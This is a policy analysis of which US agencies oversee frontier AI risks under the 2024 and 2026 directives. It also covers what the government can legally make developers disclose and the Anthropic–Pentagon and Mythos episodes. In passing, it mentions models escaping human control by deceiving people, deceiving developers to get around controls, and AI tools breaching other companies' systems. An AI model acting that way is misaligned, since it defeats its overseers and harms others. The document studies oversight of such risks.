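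Both kinds of theory can explain almost anything after the event. Downs's theory can account for agencies fighting over territory or not fighting at all. Allison allowed that officials bring personal "baggage" to their jobs, which can explain any unexpected position they take. Wilson had "grave doubts that anything worth calling 'organization theory' will ever exist." Krasner's view is just as flexible, since one can say that a president allowed whatever an agency does and lacked interest in whatever it neglects.

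Budget records could help to decide between Wilson's explanation and Krasner's. If an agency asked for money to work on loss of control and the White House refused, that would count against Wilson's. If the White House offered the money and the agency declined it, that would count against Krasner's.

Before the summer of 2026, the White House was mainly concerned with hacking, so the agencies' incentives are a reasonable explanation of why none of them claimed responsibility for loss of control. Those incentives explain less after September, because by then the president had taken up the problem personally and chosen to ask the companies to deal with it.

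## Which agencies have been given which AI risks?

Two presidents have divided responsibility for the risks of frontier AI among federal agencies. Joe Biden's October 2024 plan centered on CAISI, the civilian testing center in the Commerce Department, and covered a fairly wide range of risks. Donald Trump's June 2026 plan gave the most important decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and dealt mostly with hacking. Both plans relied on companies to submit their models voluntarily.

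### Biden's plan

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main government contact for AI developers. It also directed CAISI to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. These tests would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy," or what a model can do without human direction.

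In 2024, CAISI was instructed to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, provided that companies cooperated. It had to check whether the models could help people hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons. It also had to check whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. These last two checks amounted to looking for early signs of loss of control and rapid AI-driven AI research, but Biden did not name an agency to act if a company actually lost control of a model.

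Classified testing went to agencies that already handled classified information. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same deadline to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department led both classified and unclassified testing for those risks, and had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

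Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI shared responsibility for the classified tests for biological and chemical weapons, and had 210 days to write a joint plan. Energy would then run a pilot project with suitable facilities, while Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The plan also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. CISA had the smaller job of helping apply CAISI's guidance to critical infrastructure.

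Biden divided responsibility for protecting models from theft differently. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to work with five departments to identify weak points in the AI supply chain. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, had to consider whether foreign investors in a deal would gain access to valuable AI training methods. The committee has the legal power to impose conditions on a foreign investment, and the president can block one.

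CAISI was also supposed to collect the results from every agency that tested a model. Agencies had to send them within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If CAISI or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would inform the developer and recommend precautions, but it could not make the developer follow them. Once a year it would report to the president on what the tests had found and whether the precautions had worked.

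Developers did face one compulsory demand, under an executive order Biden issued in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### The coordination group and TRAINS

NSM-25 also created an AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of the chief AI officers of 11 departments and agencies. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence co-chaired it, and the Commerce Department was not a founding member. The group was supposed to align agencies' rules for buying and using AI in their own national security systems, not to decide who should deal with a dangerous commercial model.

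Joint work on frontier models went instead to the TRAINS task force, which Commerce announced less than a month after Biden signed the memorandum and which CAISI chaired. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and the Defense Department brought in the NSA and its own AI office, which gave CAISI access to experts it could not have hired itself. According to NIST, members would work together to develop tests, assess risks and try to make models misbehave (red-teaming). Their subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as the risks that NSM-25 listed.

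Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, so nearly all of its deadlines fell to the Trump administration. The first model tests were due in April 2025, for example, and the first annual reports in July. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

During that time CAISI's position seemed to get stronger. The agreements it signed with developers in May 2026 allow tests before and after release. Developers may also supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only the public version may not learn what the model could do for someone who got around them.

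Around the same time, the White House was considering an order that would require companies to get approval before deploying a model, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The order Trump signed a few weeks later ruled out such a requirement and gave the leading role to someone else.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House order of June 2 is mainly about hacking, and much of it concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. CISA had 30 days to issue directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. It also has to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and similar organizations get better security tools, including access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

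The Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates the use of AI to scan software for flaws, because several companies scanning the same software may report the same flaws many times, along with some that don't exist. It also checks which flaws are real and decides which repairs are most urgent. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA when setting it up. Software makers and AI companies take part voluntarily, so the clearinghouse can urge a company to fix a flaw but cannot order it to.

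Before designating a covered frontier model, the NSA director has to consult others in the Department of War, as well as the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Commerce is not on this list, so its only formal role in the order is through NIST, which is consulted on the design of the benchmark and the voluntary framework.

After the government has reviewed a covered model for up to 30 days, the developer can give early access to "trusted partners," outside organizations that the government helps it choose. This is meant to let the partners strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure before others can use the model to attack it.

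Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the order requires the agency to run its classified benchmark regardless. This is only partly right, because a company can still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and the NSA might then have to wait until the model is on sale to test it.

The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Prosecutors have legal power, but federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it is much better suited to prosecuting a criminal who uses a model than a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems without being asked to.

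### NSPM-11

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. It covers AI in the "national security enterprise," meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role. It is not addressed to the Commerce Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, both of which received Biden's memorandum.

NSPM-11 requires the NSA, the Energy Department, the Department of War and the intelligence director to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology. The partners may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, test models together and improve data center security. The NSA and the intelligence director must also propose standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The intelligence director leads on foreign AI, and the Energy Department helps plan secure computing centers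 and an "AI test range."

Trump rescinded NSM-25, which had made CAISI the main contact for developers and required other agencies to send it their test results. NIST still describes CAISI as the main contact, but this role now depends on the Commerce Department's own policy and on agreements with companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 criticizes NSM-25 for burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them depend on single suppliers. Both complaints are about how the government buys and uses AI, and the fact sheet gives no reason for dropping the parts about testing companies' models.

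NSPM-11 clearly assigns responsibility for one version of the loss-of-control problem. National security agencies must ensure that the AI systems they use are controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." So if a military AI system misbehaves, the agency using it is responsible. No similar duty covers a model that a company runs in its own data center.

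The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Under those policies, agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on. A developer that found a dangerous fault in a model already in military use would probably need an official's permission to switch it off.

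Commentators have described the June documents differently. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw both as a more cautious approach after a period in which companies had a fairly free hand. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Both have a point, because the executive order added a check on companies' models, while NSPM-11 mostly encourages agencies to adopt those models faster.

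### The unpublished framework

The administration finalized its voluntary framework on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official described the framework as a set of tests for hacking abilities but did not explain what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

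Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art," and it leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. During the 30-day review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did.

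The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, so a check before release matters more for open models. The administration may have had other reasons, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) already supported open-source AI.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. This makes sense if the main worry is what customers might do with a model. It is less useful against theft, loss of control or AI-driven research, because those problems can arise inside a company months before release.

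It is also unclear how a review by various officials fits with the NSA director's power to designate models, and there is no public explanation of what happens if they disagree about a model.

The administration has some reason to keep the threshold secret, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities the government worries about most. But the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, so the framework is unclassified. Asked about this for Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework.

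### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed and that the agreement mainly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors," who would assess whether AI systems were behaving as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to prevent their AI tools from hacking or accessing other systems "in unintended ways." Of all the 2026 documents, the pact deals most directly with loss of control of commercial models. It leaves this work to the companies and their auditors, and the reported terms do not assign any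 federal agency to receive the audits or act on a bad one.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name an official to lead White House AI policy. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton.

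### The two plans compared

In the table below, "decides" means forms the government's official view of whether a model is dangerous, and "compel" means force a developer to change, delay or withdraw it. "No clear power" refers to a model's release within the United States, because Commerce can use export controls to restrict foreign access to a model, as it did in June 2026.

| Risk | 2024: tests | 2024: decides | 2024: can compel | 2026: tests | 2026: decides | 2026: can compel |
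|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | CAISI; NSA for classified tests | CAISI or another agency | No clear power | NSA and CAISI | NSA director | No clear power |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI; classified tests still in planning | CAISI or another agency | No clear power | CAISI, with TRAINS | Unclear | No clear power |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy | Energy, for secret weapons data | No agency named | No agency named | Energy, for secret weapons data |
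| Theft of models | Intelligence director, with five departments | No agency named | Foreign investment committee, for foreign deals | NSA, War, Energy and intelligence director, for willing companies | Companies choose whether to accept help | Foreign investment committee, for foreign deals |
| Loss of control | CAISI, for autonomous abilities | CAISI or another agency | No clear power | Auditors, under the accord | Companies | No clear power |
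| Rapid AI-driven AI research | CAISI, for one such ability | CAISI or another agency | No clear power | No agency named | No agency named | No clear power |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Department of Energy legal power over nuclear information. The law makes information about nuclear weapons design secret even when someone outside the government produces it. Biden told the department to recommend steps to stop AI models from revealing such information. It isn't clear how the law would apply if a model generated part of a weapon design that wasn't in its training data.

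### Risks with no named holder

In the published 2026 documents, no agency is responsible for the risk that a company loses control of its own model, or that AI research speeds up so much that no one can test the results in time. CAISI had a small part of both jobs under NSM-25, and Trump did not reassign those duties when he rescinded the memorandum. CAISI could still test for these risks under its agreements with companies, but no presidential directive requires it to.

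NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response," which covers detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the published text doesn't assign this work to anyone. The memorandum required a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex might assign it.

The government's coverage of nuclear risk is less worrying. The Department of Energy still has its laboratories and experts, and they can still test models through TRAINS. But it no longer has a published instruction to test frontier models within 30 days of getting them or to report to the president every year. If a company stopped cooperating or the department's priorities changed, it would be hard to show that anyone had neglected a duty.

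Biological and chemical weapons remain part of CAISI's work, but nobody has a role like the NSA director's for them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects AI to have a "Mythos moment" in biology, like the one in hacking in April, according to Horizon. Many people are skeptical, but if Ball is right, the government would have to decide quickly whether the NSA, CAISI or a health agency should judge how dangerous the model involved was.

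### The case for and against moving the work to the NSA

Responsibility shifted only partly from civilian to intelligence agencies. The NSA was already responsible for classified cyber tests under Biden. In 2026 it also gained the power to designate models, a leading role in protecting companies from theft, and a role in setting the test methods for national security agencies. CAISI was no longer formally the place where the government collected its results. But two civilian agencies, the Treasury and CISA, also gained work, and CAISI kept its testing agreements. Horizon noted that Commerce became more central again in the weeks after the June documents came out.

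The idea also predated Mythos. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future looked uncertain, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pointed to the Department of Energy, the military and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate the risk of AI helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

There is a good case for giving the NSA the cyber work. It has strong technical experts and knows from its intelligence work how foreign attackers operate. A tester without that knowledge might overestimate a model that repeats familiar tricks, or fail to notice when a model has found a method only a few governments know. The NSA can also test a model against secret techniques without revealing them to the developer or the public. CAISI would have needed the NSA's help with this anyway, which is why Biden had already given the NSA the classified tests.

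One objection is that the NSA may want to use the same AI abilities it is supposed to assess. It gathers foreign intelligence, and its director also leads U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. A software flaw that a model discovers might be useful to both organizations as long as nobody fixes it. The June order does not require the NSA to tell the Treasury's clearinghouse about flaws it finds while testing models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, but outsiders would find it much harder to see which duty the NSA was putting first.

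A second problem is the lack of an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark has a mistake, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company refused early access can't tell whether officials treated it fairly.

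OpenAI and others in the industry would prefer a civilian agency, which might be more open about its methods. But AI companies have an interest in which agency examines them, and may prefer one that depends on their goodwill.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government keep the final decision but add an independent assessment. The Defense Department would choose research centers that already do classified work for it, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

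The proposal would probably catch technical mistakes. The centers do not depend on AI companies for money, so they would have little reason to assess a model leniently. But because they depend on the Defense Department, they might hesitate to challenge the NSA when its own interests were at stake. They could also assess only the models that companies had agreed to hand over.

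## What can the government legally require AI developers to disclose?

No federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to tell the government about their models. Officials who want information from an unwilling company have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as preparing factories for war or keeping military technology away from rivals. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, these laws could not together create a full licensing system, though some could supply parts of one.

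California and New York have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. State officials may therefore learn things about a model that its developer doesn't have to tell the federal government.

### The Defense Production Act

The strongest federal power to demand information comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," which includes requiring reports, taking sworn testimony and inspecting a company's records or property. Anyone who willfully refuses can be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to $10,000, a tiny sum for a frontier developer.

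The information has to help the government carry out the act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can support national defense. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense several times, and it now includes homeland security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses section 705 for one-time surveys of industries that supply the military. Before 2024, the bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

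President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied the power to AI developers. In January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies that it thought were developing the largest models, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal, which is on govinfo, applied to anyone in the United States who planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations, such as adding two numbers). It also applied to anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

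Every quarter, a company would have sent the bureau a short notice of its plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions had to cover how the company protected its training runs and model files from theft, who owned the files, and how its models had performed in safety tests. The bureau wanted to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

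The quarterly schedule could have delayed disclosure by months. A company that decided on a training run on April 16, the day after a deadline, would not have had to report it until July 15, and its detailed answers might have arrived in mid-August or later. A company that ran no safety tests would have had no results to report, and the proposal did not let the bureau order tests or delay a training run.

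Still, the rule would have covered a model whether or not the company released it. The bureau's definition of a dangerous model also included one that could escape human control by deceiving people, so Commerce would have received information about loss of control.

The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order to collect the reports. The revocation did not affect section 705, which only Congress can repeal, so a president could demand the same information again without a new law.

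That is true only while the act is in force, and Congress has recently renewed it for a few months at a time. Most of the act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap spending law from September 2026 extended it only to December 11, 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House bill would extend it to 2031, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bureau that needs a year to write a reporting rule can't be sure the act will still be in force when it finishes.

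Title I of the act gives the president powers beyond collecting information. The president can require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In theory, a president could use Title I to divert a developer's computers from a dangerous project. The Institute for Law & AI thought this would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before it. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

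### Export controls

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad or show to foreigners. They give the government information only as a by-product, because a company that needs a license has to describe what it wants to export. But the bureau can use them to stop a company quickly, by sending it an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now requires a license. This avoids the months of public comment that a new regulation usually involves.

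Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends over AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who has them can run or alter the model. A customer who uses the model over the internet gets only its answers.

The legal case for applying export controls to model weights is fairly strong. Giving weights to a foreigner is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and such a release can count as an export even inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a control on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. Commerce could still control one company's weights by letter. Export controls generally don't apply to software that a developer has already published, so they do little to restrict open models.

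The case for controlling access is much weaker. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But that month, Commerce treated foreigners' access to two Anthropic models as an export.

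The best argument for Commerce's position is that access makes distillation possible, and so may reveal some of the underlying technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the same regulations let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised another possibility, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit a model that explains how to build a particular weapon, but the June letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such item. A pending bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress doubt it already has that power.

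Anthropic cooperated with Commerce instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), although a customer with staff in Canada did sue. A company may comply with a legally doubtful letter, rather than challenge it, to keep the government's goodwill.

### Emergency powers and foreign investment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president investigate, regulate or block transactions that involve a foreign country or citizen. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In January 2024 the Biden administration used this law to propose a rule requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who might be training models capable of cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American developers using their own computers.

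The law also has an exception for "informational materials," and it isn't clear whether that protects a model or its answers. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president, in an emergency, close down certain devices that emit radio waves. Data centers might fit the wording, but no president has ever used this power. When Lawfare considered which laws could support compulsory vetting of models, it dismissed both laws fairly quickly and left the Defense Production Act as the main candidate.

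The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States covers less of the industry. It reviews only deals with foreign investors, so it has no role when a developer raises its money solely from Americans. Between 2012 and mid-2024, presidents blocked six deals on its recommendation. All six involved Chinese investors, and in three the target was a chip company or a maker of chip-making equipment.

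### Contracts, industry studies and voluntary agreements

The government can ask for much more from companies that want its business. A president can order agencies to put a standard clause in their contracts if the clause has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably accept a clause on AI safety. Such a clause could require a contractor to report every large training run, including runs for models the government doesn't buy. However, a company could avoid the clause by giving up federal contracts.

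The Trump administration has shown more interest in clauses about how the government can use the AI it buys. The contract terms it proposed in 2026 would allow any lawful use, according to HSF Kramer. Those terms would give the government more control over its own purchases but no more information about unreleased models.

The Federal Trade Commission can require companies to hand over confidential business information for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It could use this power to ask frontier developers about models they haven't released. But its job is to protect consumers and competition, and in 2024 the Institute for Law & AI saw little sign that the FTC wanted to take on AI safety.

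Voluntary agreements provide the most detailed information, because CAISI's staff can test a model directly instead of reading a company's description of it. But the review under the June 2026 executive order is timed to a model's release, so it doesn't cover models that developers have no plans to release.

HSF Kramer warns that if a company stays out of the voluntary process, Commerce could respond with sudden export controls. This threat is probably most effective against a company that plans to launch a product and could lose foreign customers.

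### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold as the proposed federal rule, 10^26 operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

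A loss of control counts as an incident if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, even if nobody gets hurt, as long as this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

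New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

An emergency official in Sacramento could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model before anyone at CAISI does. California can share incident reports with the federal government but doesn't have to. Its emergency office mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it may struggle to tell whether a company's summary leaves out something important.

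The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A document from one sponsor's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but still let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states could no longer go further than Congress. Transformer later reported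 that the clause blocking state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large American developer trains a model in the United States using more than 10^26 operations, and uses it only to help its own researchers build the next model. It never sells the model or lets outsiders use it. Rapid AI research driven by AI might well start this way.

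The table shows what each power would let an official do.

| Power | Learn that the model exists | Test it | Stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes, if the president orders reports again | Perhaps, as an inspection of property | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | No | Perhaps, by diverting computers |
| Export controls | Only if the developer seeks a license | No | For foreign staff, if courts agree |
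| Emergency economic powers | Only through a foreign transaction | No | Only the foreign transaction |
| Foreign investment review | Only during a foreign investment | Only as a condition of the deal | Only as a condition of the deal |
| Federal contracts | If a contract requires it | If a contract requires it | If a contract requires it |
| Federal Trade Commission study | Yes, if the commission asks | No | No |
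| Voluntary agreements | If the developer chooses | If the developer chooses | No |
| California law | Probably, from risk summaries | No | No |
| New York law, from 2027 | At least after a reportable incident | No | No |

Currently, a federal official would probably learn about the model only if the developer, an employee or someone in California told them. A president could change that fairly easily by ordering new reports under section 705.

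The government would have a harder time testing a model if the developer objected. An official could argue that a model is company property and that section 705 allows inspections of property. But the power to look through a company's records or visit its buildings may not include running experiments on its software for several weeks.

Stopping the model would be harder still. The June export letter at first covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, so Commerce could try to keep foreign staff away from an internal model. Anthropic had to shut out all its users because it couldn't quickly tell which of them were foreign. A developer knows much more about its employees than its customers, so it could move foreign staff to other projects while citizens and permanent residents kept working on the model. This would slow the research, perhaps by a lot, but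 the research wouldn't have to stop.

### Trade secrets, compelled speech and overreach

Developers worry that required reports would expose their trade secrets. The bureau acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing confidential information from these surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. California also exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests.

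These rules protect companies' information from publication but not from hackers. A government file on how every leading developer guards its model weights would be very useful to a foreign spy. The bureau could lower the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices instead of collecting copies.

A developer might also argue that mandatory reports violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. But courts are much more willing to let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the number of operations in a training run or the result of a test. A developer's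 estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, so California's summaries may be more vulnerable to this challenge than the old federal proposal.

Export controls raise a different free speech problem when they prevent publication. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The government could argue that model weights are different because they are useful only to a computer, while people can read source code and learn from it.

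The third complaint is overreach. When Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, some Republican officials, libertarians and industry groups argued that Congress meant the act to increase production, not restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI found this argument weak, but it was uneasy about requiring reports indefinitely, because earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one point in time. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush complained that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

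The bureau defended its rule by arguing that the military and its suppliers would come to depend on advanced models and needed to know which ones were safe. This is less convincing for a model that no supplier can buy. For such a model, the bureau could still argue, as it also did in defending the rule, that foreign adversaries might steal it and use it against the United States. A court might accept that, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law.

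Commerce took a bigger legal risk with its June export letter. The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted access for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about those agencies, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. A new demand for reports would be easier to defend because Congress explicitly gave the president power to collect information, but has never clearly given Commerce power over remote access to a model.

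## What has divided responsibility led to in practice?

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk. Within weeks, other parts of the government were asking the company for its newest model. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to take two models off the market for 18 days. Meanwhile, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Some of this trouble arose because no part of the government was clearly responsible for the risks of frontier AI, but politics, staff cuts and secrecy also contributed.

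### The Pentagon's blacklist

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic grew out of a contract, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When they couldn't agree, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," the first time an American business had received that label. Defense contractors could no longer use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

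Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. A judge blocked it in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that a federal judge had called it "Orwellian." But in April a federal appeals court declined to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The rulings probably came from different cases, since MeriTalk reported two separate legal disputes between the company and the government. By mid-April, Anthropic couldn't take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

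Even the Pentagon didn't stop using Anthropic's technology. Axios reported that it still had Claude, the company's main model, in some highly sensitive systems, but under old terms and without the latest updates. The NSA, which is part of the same department, was using the new Mythos model in April. Two months later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, during what DiMolfetta called the supply chain dispute.

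Civilian agencies had little stake in the original argument. For example, one administration official told Axios that the Department of Energy wanted Anthropic's help because it was worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid. By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. One source described the guidance as a way to "save face and bring em back in." But on April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

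Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, explained in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that when the government regulates a company through a contract, the agency that negotiates the contract ends up setting policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions, she said, because they don't want to be bound by another agency's failed negotiation.

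Divided responsibility probably doesn't explain the whole dispute. An AI regulator probably wouldn't have had any say over the terms on which the military buys software, and the president, who has authority over every agency, took the Pentagon's side at first. Politics explains that decision better. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of scaring people to get regulations that suited it, and Axios found that some officials relished applying the label.

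Divided responsibility may even have limited the damage. If one body had controlled all the government's dealings with AI companies and had agreed with the Pentagon, the NSA might not have been testing Mythos in April.

### The response to Mythos

The government had some warning about Mythos. Vance and Bessent held their call with technology executives about a week before the release, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Anthropic also briefed senior officials on what the model could do, and its discussions included CISA and CAISI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The company offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but at launch it wasn't clear whether anyone had accepted, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity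 experts rattled* noted.

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. It would instead give the model to about 50 organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell joined Bessent's meeting with the heads of five large banks that day. Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the warning was about a danger to the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

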